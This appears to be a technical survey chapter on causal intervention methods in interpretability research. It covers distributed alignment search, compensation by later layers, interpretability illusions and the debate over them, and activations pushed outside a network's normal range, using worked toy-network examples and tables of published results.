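The measure can be an internal feature instead of the model's output. Mueller revisited an earlier analysis of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. That analysis had found an internal feature for "next item in the sequence" but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the output, he found features earlier in the model that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

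### When later layers compensate

When a swap doesn't change the output, the copied component may still have mattered, because later layers may have made up for the change. *PatchLens* instead gives the usual reading, that the relevant information was somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues had noticed "backup" heads in the IOI task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred word. In their examples, replacing an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less.

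In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that directly adds 1.0 to the score would then seem to add only 0.3. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

Compensation can be even stronger in a particular circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. An experimenter who only counted right and wrong answers might have seen almost no effect from removing the name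 movers.

The backups are also hard to find while the main heads still work. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a known backup above another head 60% of the time, close to chance. Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew once the name movers were removed, which raised the figure to 94%. This method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and its results were weaker elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, its scores agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

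Researchers disagree about what compensation is. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Compensation was usually partial, varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to a rescaling step that divides the residual stream by its size, and doubted that one mechanism could explain the rest.

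Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains most of it: later components already push against the earlier one in the normal run, and removing the earlier component simply releases that push. They test this by changing a component's state gradually. A dose λ of 1 is its normal state, −1 is its state on a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

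contribution = own + γλ

If own = 0 and γ = −0.5, the contribution is −0.5 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and +0.5 after a full swap. Someone who sees only two of these points may think a backup has switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in four models judging whether statements were true. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ with a typical error of 9% of the range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. But these results come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

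Gong and colleagues' figures for the backup heads, 0.57 before and 1.68 after, fit either account, because a line can pass through any two points. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one by one, existing suppression faded and the backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads released the suppression but didn't reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads seem to respond to something other than the loss of that direct input.

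Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without an intervention, each layer in five of seven model families tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and adjusts the strength of this correction to the previous layer's output. In these models, the next layer may partly undo a copied layer output before it reaches the rest of the network. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the correction can't fully explain them. If a swap doesn't change the output, an experimenter can check for compensation by repeating the swap while holding later components at their original values. If the output now changes, the component mattered and the first result was a false negative.

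## Distributed alignment search: learning which part of a state to swap

A residual stream vector carries many pieces of information at once, so copying all of it moves more than the one variable an explanation names. Experimenters want to copy only the part that holds that variable. Li and colleagues point out that copying only selected neurons, the individual numbers in the state, assumes that each variable has its own neurons, whereas networks often spread a variable over directions that share neurons with other variables. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which directions to copy.

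### A network whose neurons mix two variables

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very small network. It takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and computes whether both are true:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four input combinations. The proposed explanation is that it keeps the two inputs as separate variables, V₁ and V₂, and then combines them.

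Suppose neuron h₁ holds V₁, and let (0, 1) be the base and (1, 1) the source. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ stays true, so the counterfactual label is "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value, 0.60, and h₂ keeps its base value, 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Copying h₂ instead gives −0.86, which also means "false", so neither neuron alone holds V₁.

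The variable is there, but it lies at an angle to the neurons. The weights rotate the input by 20° (0.94 is the cosine of 20° and 0.34 the sine), and rotating the state back gives new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

The base state is now (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true".

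Here the patched state equals the source state, so copying the whole state would have worked too. The source (1, 0) is a better test because both runs output "false" without intervention, but copying y₁ still produces (1, 1) and the output "true".

In a trained network, nobody knows the right angle in advance. The table shows the output for various angles between the copied direction and the h₁ axis, with (0, 1) as the base. Both outputs should be positive.

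| Angle of the copied direction | Output with source (1, 1) | Output with source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (neuron h₁ itself) | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.09 |

A search that used only the source (1, 1) would overshoot 20°, and one that used only (1, 0) would undershoot it, so the search needs a variety of pairs. Even with all 16 possible pairs, the score doesn't determine the angle exactly, because every angle from about 14° to 23° passes all of them. Neuron h₁, which is 20° off, passes 15 of the 16, an IIA of 94%.

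### The algorithm

DAS does the same thing for states with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The experimenter chooses a site, a high-level variable and a number of coordinates *k*. If the state has *d* numbers, DAS learns a *d* × *d* orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the state without stretching it. The transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Training repeats these steps over many pairs:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and save the two states at the site, h_b and h_s.
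2. Multiply both states by R.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Multiply the result by Rᵀ, write it into the base run, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to make that label more probable. The network's own weights never change.

If R_k stands for the first *k* rows of R, steps 2 to 4 amount to

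h_new = h_b + R_kᵀ (R_k h_s − R_k h_b)

The part of the state orthogonal to the *k* chosen directions keeps its base value. If *k* = *d*, the formula reduces to whole-state patching. To align two variables at the same site, the experimenter gives each its own block of coordinates and can swap in their values from two different sources at once.

Step 5 uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average over pairs of −log *p*(counterfactual label after the swap)

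The loss for one pair is 2.30 if the network gives the label a probability of 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. Gradient descent can't use the IIA directly, because the IIA changes only when the network's answer flips, so training uses the loss, which changes with every small adjustment to R.

Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible map could replace the rotation, although a high score is much weaker evidence when the map is non-linear.

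### Hierarchical equality

Their main experiment used the earlier task, in which the network sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it made no errors and fitted DAS to three high-level models. One computes whether each pair matches and compares the results. Another first computes only whether the first pair matches and leaves the rest to the final step. The last stores only the identity of the first object. Because all three models give the right answer on every input, only swaps can distinguish them.

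The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where *k* is the number of coordinates for each variable. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| High-level model | Layer 1, *k* = 1 | Layer 1, *k* = 2 | Layer 1, *k* = 8 | Layer 2, *k* = 8 | Layer 3, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' equality | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First pair's equality | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
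| First object's identity | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The two equalities are in layer 1 and mostly gone by layer 2, presumably because the network has combined them by then. These results are the best of three runs, scored on the training swaps. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain them, since R has only 256 entries here and the training set had 640,000 pairs.

Geiger and colleagues also used DAS to check whether a state that seems to encode a relation actually encodes the identities of the related objects. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one, inside the subspace the first had found, to swap the identity of a single object. In the equality network this scored 0.51 at best, so the subspace seems to encode the relation itself. The same check on BERT scored 0.97 to 0.98, which showed that the subspace encoded the two separate word identities mentioned earlier.

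They compared DAS with a search over neurons, which reached only 0.60 in layer 1 for the model with both equalities. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the search would miss a variable held by neurons 2, 7 and 11. The paper also gives the same nine scores for this search on the equality network and on BERT, which is almost certainly a copying error.

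Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, repeated the task on a similar network with a better neuron search, which could combine any of the 48 hidden neurons and choose how strongly to change each one. It reached an average IIA of 0.993, against 0.997 for DAS, so this task doesn't show that a rotation is necessary. Their other tasks provide better evidence that it is. In a network that adds 4-bit binary numbers, searches over unrotated neurons found the carry bits with an IIA of at most 0.79, while DAS reached 0.99.

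### Boundless DAS and a price question

DAS leaves the choice of *k* to the experimenter, who has to repeat the training for each value. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made *k* part of the search, in a version they call Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight *m* between 0 and 1:

new coordinate = (1 − *m*) × base value + *m* × source value

The weights form a block with soft edges, and training adjusts both the rotation and the positions of the edges. The edges sharpen during training, and every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1 for the final test.

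Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, which was large for this kind of work at the time. Each prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, followed by a price. Alpaca answered 85% of them correctly. Wu and colleagues tested four explanations.

| High-level model | What it computes along the way | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
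|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the limits | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | The two limits, as one value | 0.60 | 0.72 |

They concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. But the rejected explanations scored above their floors. An IIA of 0.72, for example, is almost halfway between the floor of 0.60 and the model's own accuracy of 0.85. Each IIA is the maximum over many layers and token positions, which raises every explanation's score a little.

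More importantly, the learned directions also worked on prompts unlike those used in training. Wu and colleagues trained the rotation with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 0.95, the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the new prompts. In two other tests, they put irrelevant text in front of the instruction or had the model answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best IIA was 0.83 and accuracy was 0.84 in both. A rotation that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed the "True" or "False" test.

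### Automating the choice of site

Boundless DAS still needs a separate run for every layer and token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to choose the positions. This transformer receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's internal states on both prompts. It uses these to select which tokens to swap and which subspace to copy.

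HyperDAS was evaluated on RAVEL, a benchmark that requires a method to change one attribute of an entity and leave its others alone. For example, if the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is a sentence about Paris, swapping the country should make Llama3-8B answer "France", but swapping a different attribute should leave the answer as "Austria". The score averages success on the two kinds of swap. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for an earlier version of DAS that always copies at the last token of the entity's name.

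This version of HyperDAS can read a concept from one position in the source and write it to a different position in the base. For cities, it usually read from the last token of the name and wrote to the token before it. If a concept has a definite location, reading and writing should use the same position. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a second version that treats base and source alike, and the average score fell to 76.9. Nearly all of the drop came from verbs, one of the five categories. The second version did slightly better on cities.

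They also had to stop the second transformer from learning to check whether the prompt asked about the targeted attribute and swap only if it did. This shortcut would have earned a high score without finding the concept, so they hid the relevant part of the base prompt from the transformer.

PLOT, a method from Chang and colleagues, finds the site without gradient descent. It records how swapping each high-level variable changes the answer, and how swapping each candidate site changes the network's output. A site that holds a variable should produce a pattern of changes similar to that variable's. PLOT then matches all the variables to all the sites together using optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch.

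PLOT can also choose a layer, with DAS then finding the subspace. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a full DAS search over 26 layers took about 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 0.896. When PLOT chose the layers, the search took 25 minutes and reached 0.875. On binary addition, PLOT with DAS matched full DAS at 0.991 in less than a third of the time.

### Training towards the model's own answers

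All the methods so far except PLOT's matching step train towards counterfactual labels, which come from running the high-level model, so the experimenter has to write down a complete algorithm before studying the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this. One is CDAS, which Bao and colleagues developed in 2026 to steer models. CDAS learns a single direction by training towards the whole distribution of outputs that the model itself produces on prompts that elicit a concept. Once trained, it can set that direction to a fixed value without a source run.

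The other is Muratore and Mathis's own method. The experimenter lists the answers a variable can lead to and states a rule for what a swap should do. For example, a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts has options labelled X, C, P and A, with the correct answer in second place. The variable is the position of the correct option, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes the source's value. If the model favours the fourth option in the source, the swap should make it answer "A" to the coconut question. The training target is the model's own probabilities for the four options in the source, so the experimenter does not need correct answers or hand-picked pairs.

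At one site in Gemma-2-2B, this method scored 90.2% and DAS scored 91.7% with the same amount of training. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS in all six comparisons. Muratore and Mathis connect the worse results with how the model spreads its probability over many possible answers on RAVEL.

The choice of training target matters more when the model is wrong. The training set had 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answers about 80% correctly, and the test set had 111 new pairs in which the model got the source question wrong. The swap carried the model's wrong answer into the base run 85.9% of the time after training on the model's own probabilities, compared with 72.1% after training on the correct answers. A swap is supposed to reveal what the model's state holds, which on these questions differs from the correct answer.

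### Testing on swaps the search has not used

DAS fits its parameters to data, unlike a swap that copies the whole state at a site picked by hand. In a large model, it has many parameters: for Alpaca, R is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries. That gives the search enough freedom to find directions that produce the right output on the training pairs but not on other pairs.

Wu and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they ran Boundless DAS on a model with the same design but random weights, which can't do the price task. The best IIA in training was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common label. IIA fell to 0% on all their transfer tests.

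Perfect training scores are therefore weak evidence in a large model, and experimenters now routinely hold out some pairs for testing. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, months and weekdays, trains DAS on 3,584 pairs and tests it on 512 others. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 512 swaps determine the score to within about 6 percentage points. The paper also starts the search within the directions along which the model's states vary most.

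A held-out test can show that a learned subspace doesn't generalize. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two versions of a language model, with 1,024 training pairs. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096-dimensional state. Choosing a subspace of that size means setting about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 4,000 per training pair. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the exact counterfactual label once in one version of the model and eight times in the other. This counts against those two subspaces, but it doesn't prove that the models lack a carry variable. As Wu and colleagues say of their own method, the search might have missed it, or the model might represent it non-linearly.

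Researchers also have to choose the layer, the token position, *k* and the random seed, and picking whichever of many runs scores best on the test pairs inflates the reported score. Chang and colleagues avoid this by using separate sets of pairs to fit the alignment, make these choices and compute the final score.

How much the new pairs differ from the training pairs also matters. If an experimenter splits pairs at random, the same prompt can appear in both the training and test sets. Muratore and Mathis changed the labels on the multiple-choice options after training. Their subspaces and those from DAS passed every swap when both prompts used lowercase letters. When the base prompt used digits and the source kept the original letters, they passed only 45% to 49%, compared with 32% for doing nothing. The model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it must be using something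 besides these subspaces when the labels are digits. More test pairs with letters would not have revealed this.

*Perturbation* (2026) objects that DAS is trained on the same measure later used to evaluate it, so it may recover the researcher's hypothesis instead of the model's own representation. Good scores on held-out pairs don't rule this out on their own, because a direction that changes the output but plays no part in the model's normal computation will probably change the output on new pairs too.

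## Swaps that work through pathways the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that simply returns its input to show how a swap can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use. The network has three hidden units. On input *x* their state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output adds them up with the weights (0, 2, 1):

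output = 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*

The third unit carries the signal. The first is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is a dormant direction, which is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it were changed.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as it should. Copying only the first unit has no effect because its weight is zero, and copying only the second replaces 0 with 0. But suppose the experimenter copies along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two units:

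1. The base state has a component of 1/√2 along this direction, and the source state has 5/√2.
2. To match the source, the swap adds 4/√2 times the direction, which raises the first and second units by 2 each.
3. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The swap works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100%. But the change reaches the output through the second unit, which is inactive when the network runs normally. The two inputs differ in the first unit, and because the direction mixes both units, swapping along it turns that difference into a change in the second.

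Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They also show that an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions is the most effective. If the copied direction makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, which peaks at 45°. DAS is optimized to find directions that change the output, so its objective favors such mixtures wherever they exist.

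### A direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from one of the names, mainly by signalling that name's position in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. At the last token, they used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer-8 MLP contributes little to the task.

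A null-space check tests whether a learned direction relies on a dormant pathway. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so its null space, the set of hidden-state directions that have no effect on the MLP's output, has at least 2,304 dimensions. The check splits the learned direction into a part that lies in the null space and a remainder that can affect the output, then swaps along each separately. If the remainder is dormant, swapping along it alone should do little.

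Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so they counted as readable the 192 dimensions that the three main name movers use to compute where to attend. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. A value of 100% means that the correct name no longer has the higher logit on average, and a negative value means that the swap increased its lead.

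| What the swap copies | Logit difference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, unread part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

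In the MLP, patching the learned direction removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole state slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its unread part is removed, although patching that part alone has no effect. In the residual stream, the readable part alone keeps most of the effect. Patching the learned direction there also has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute this kind of excess largely to the training objective.

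Other evidence supports the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Swapping along the computed direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference. They also found that only the heads known to signal the name's position made a contribution to the DAS direction that depended on the order of the names.

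Two further experiments tested the MLP. The first used a trained 100-dimensional subspace, since one direction might be too few to capture what the layer represents. Swapping this subspace removed 62% of the logit difference, with an IIA of 13%. The second separated the readable and unread parts of each direction and copied both, so that a difference in one could no longer change the other. This reduced the effect to 17%, whereas the same operation in the residual stream left the effect intact.

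They then ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one, learned a direction in its hidden activations, swapped along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap of this kind is poor evidence about what the trained MLP computes.

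They therefore expect such directions to be common. Suppose one component writes a signal to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and an MLP sits in between. The MLP's input contains the signal, so some hidden direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output will probably vary with it. The MLP's output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some other hidden direction can write the signal. A mixture of the two directions should pass a swap test in any such MLP, whether or not the model uses that layer for the task. This argument from the network's structure is plausible, but they tested it on only two tasks.

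The result could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. In the three-unit network, for example, the sum and the difference of the first two units both equal *x*, and their effects on the output are *x* and −*x*, which cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they find it unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in one MLP after another.

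### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the MLP's hidden activations to make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt, such as "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". This often worked, but copying the whole MLP state, or only the readable part of the direction, had almost no effect.

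This may explain a puzzle about editing models. Alongside the noise experiments described earlier, Meng's group introduced ROME, which changes a fact by adding a simple "rank-one" matrix to an MLP's output matrix W:

W′ = W + **ab**ᵀ

A rank-one edit adds (**b** · **h**)**a** to the MLP's output for a hidden state **h**. A swap along a single direction **v** adds (**v** · **h**_s − **v** · **h**_b)W**v**. Both add a fixed vector multiplied by a single number computed from the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any such swap between two prompts, some rank-one edit has exactly the same effect on the MLP's output at that token.

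The reverse holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, setting the hidden state's component along some vector to zero could closely imitate ROME edits. With the vector's unread part removed, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained.

Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that ROME also works in layers where the model does not seem to store the fact. The three-unit network shows how this is possible. Changing its output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) makes it output 5 for the input 1 by using the first unit, which previously had no effect on the output. This edit is enough for someone who only wants a different answer, but its success doesn't show where the network stored the original one.

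### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They largely reproduced the IOI results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but disagreed with Makelov et al. about what these results mean.

They first point out that the MLP direction fails by the usual standard. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right, so an IIA of 4.2% means DAS found nothing relevant in the MLP. The 46.7% comes from a different measure, which can exaggerate small effects. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour.

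That example is far from the actual experiment, where the average logit difference was about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for a single component, because several heads carry the signal.

A result in the reply itself supports them on this point. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. Yet leaving either of these two out of the full set of heads lowered IIA more than leaving out any other head. If an IIA of 0% doesn't show that these heads are irrelevant, an IIA of 4% can't show that the MLP direction is irrelevant.

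Still, the experiment is mainly a warning for researchers who measure success by partial changes in the logit difference. The IIA was low, so a researcher who used that measure would have rejected the MLP direction, and the false explanation would not have passed the swap test.

The factual-recall directions had a much higher success rate, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction can pass such a test by always producing the answer "Rome", and it would probably fail on any other pair. The objection is strong because DAS overfits easily. The experiment shows that a learned direction can change an answer when copying the whole MLP state doesn't, but not that such a direction would succeed on held-out facts. The objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new names, objects and places, and on a new sentence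 template.

Their most basic objection is to the null-space check. The states a network produces usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a large component that those layers ignore. They argue that the check would reject correct explanations, including the one based on the third unit of the three-unit network. They would treat any dormant pathways found in real models as discoveries about the network's causal structure, not as illusions.

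### Running the check on the three-unit network

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output depends only on the state's component in that direction. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not.

Wu and colleagues keep the readable part at this length. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with the readable part is 0.8. The swap adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the base state, which gives (1, 0.32, 1.16) and an output of 1.8. The full swap gave 5, so the check removes 80% of the effect and flags the third unit as an illusion.

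However, Makelov and colleagues describe the check as a swap along the subspace that the readable part spans, which means rescaling that part to unit length. The direction becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5. The swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), giving (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the check. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the illusion effect larger, but in this swap it removes the effect.

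The table gives both versions for three directions. The last is the one along which the network's real states vary.

| Copied direction | State after the full swap | Output after the full swap | Output, readable part not rescaled | Output, readable part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

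The check flags all three directions without rescaling, and the supposed illusion loses the least. With rescaling, all three pass. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't identify the true direction here, but their calculation doesn't apply to the version used for the IOI results.

The rescaled check can't fail in this network, because the output is a single number that depends on only one direction. The readable part of every direction is therefore the same apart from its length. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 readable dimensions, so the readable part of a learned direction might not carry the signal. Results from the three-unit network therefore don't show whether the check is reliable in a real model.

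It also can't show which direction is the true one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their example are artificial. If we describe the same hidden layer in rotated coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the coordinate that carries *x* to the output, and of the other two, one is disconnected and one is dormant. Preferring the third unit means assuming that the original units are the right parts to analyze. For real models, Makelov and colleagues defend a weaker assumption, that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units because they tend to do different kinds of work.

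The example proves that a swap can succeed on every pair of inputs by changing a unit that never varies when the network runs normally. Three findings suggest that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small is an illusion: the readable part of the direction has little effect, copying the whole MLP state fails, and the swap also works with random weights. The first finding, a drop in the null-space check, would be much weaker evidence without the other two. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where earlier layers can't send a signal around the site at the same token, and also checking learned directions by other means.

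### States outside the network's normal range

In normal operation, the three-unit network never produces the state (3, 2, 1), because its second unit is always 0. Even the textbook swap produces a state outside the network's normal range, (1, 0, 5), because the first and third units are always equal when the network runs without intervention.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and the states for some class fill a disc of radius *r*. Take a source state at the disc's right edge, (*r*, 0) from the centre, and a base state at its top edge, (0, *r*). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

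√(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*

This is outside the disc. Most swaps are less extreme. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of swaps land outside it. But an experimenter who tries every pair will produce some that do.

Swapping single coordinates always keeps activations within their natural range only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. If the range is also convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. The same holds for the rotated coordinates that DAS learns.

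Another way to reduce the problem is therefore to choose subspaces whose values vary independently. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream in this way without measuring the effect of any swap. They learn a rotation that makes each state's nearest neighbour within each subspace as close as possible, which tends to reduce the dependence between subspaces. They argue that their method is unlikely to choose the mixtures behind the illusion. In the three-unit network, for example, the sum and the difference of the first two units are always equal, so each completely determines the other. The method would tend to keep the original units separate instead.

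Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on known circuits in GPT-2 small. They changed one piece of information at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of swapping was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means an even spread, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative they tried and 0.21 for random subspaces. This supports their choice of subspaces but doesn't directly test for dormant pathways.

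To see how common unnatural states are in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods on language models:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of state
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping with Boundless DAS on the price task described earlier

They measured how far the altered states would have to move, in total, to match a set of natural states. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

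### When an unnatural state matters

Some departures from the natural range have no effect on the rest of the computation. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output will be the same. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless, and they call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

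One of their examples is a swap that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A network decides between two classes by the sign of

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂ on real inputs, so only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the decision. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives *y* = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, exactly the source's value. An experimenter could conclude that *h*₂ carries the decision, although its effect normally cancels. This is the kind of cancellation that might also explain the MLP result in GPT-2 small. Grant and colleagues think that it is unlikely in practical models.

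In another example, a silent unit is switched on by the average-difference method instead of a swap. A network computes three hidden units from four numbers, sets negative results to 0, and adds the units up. A positive total means class A.

u₁ = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

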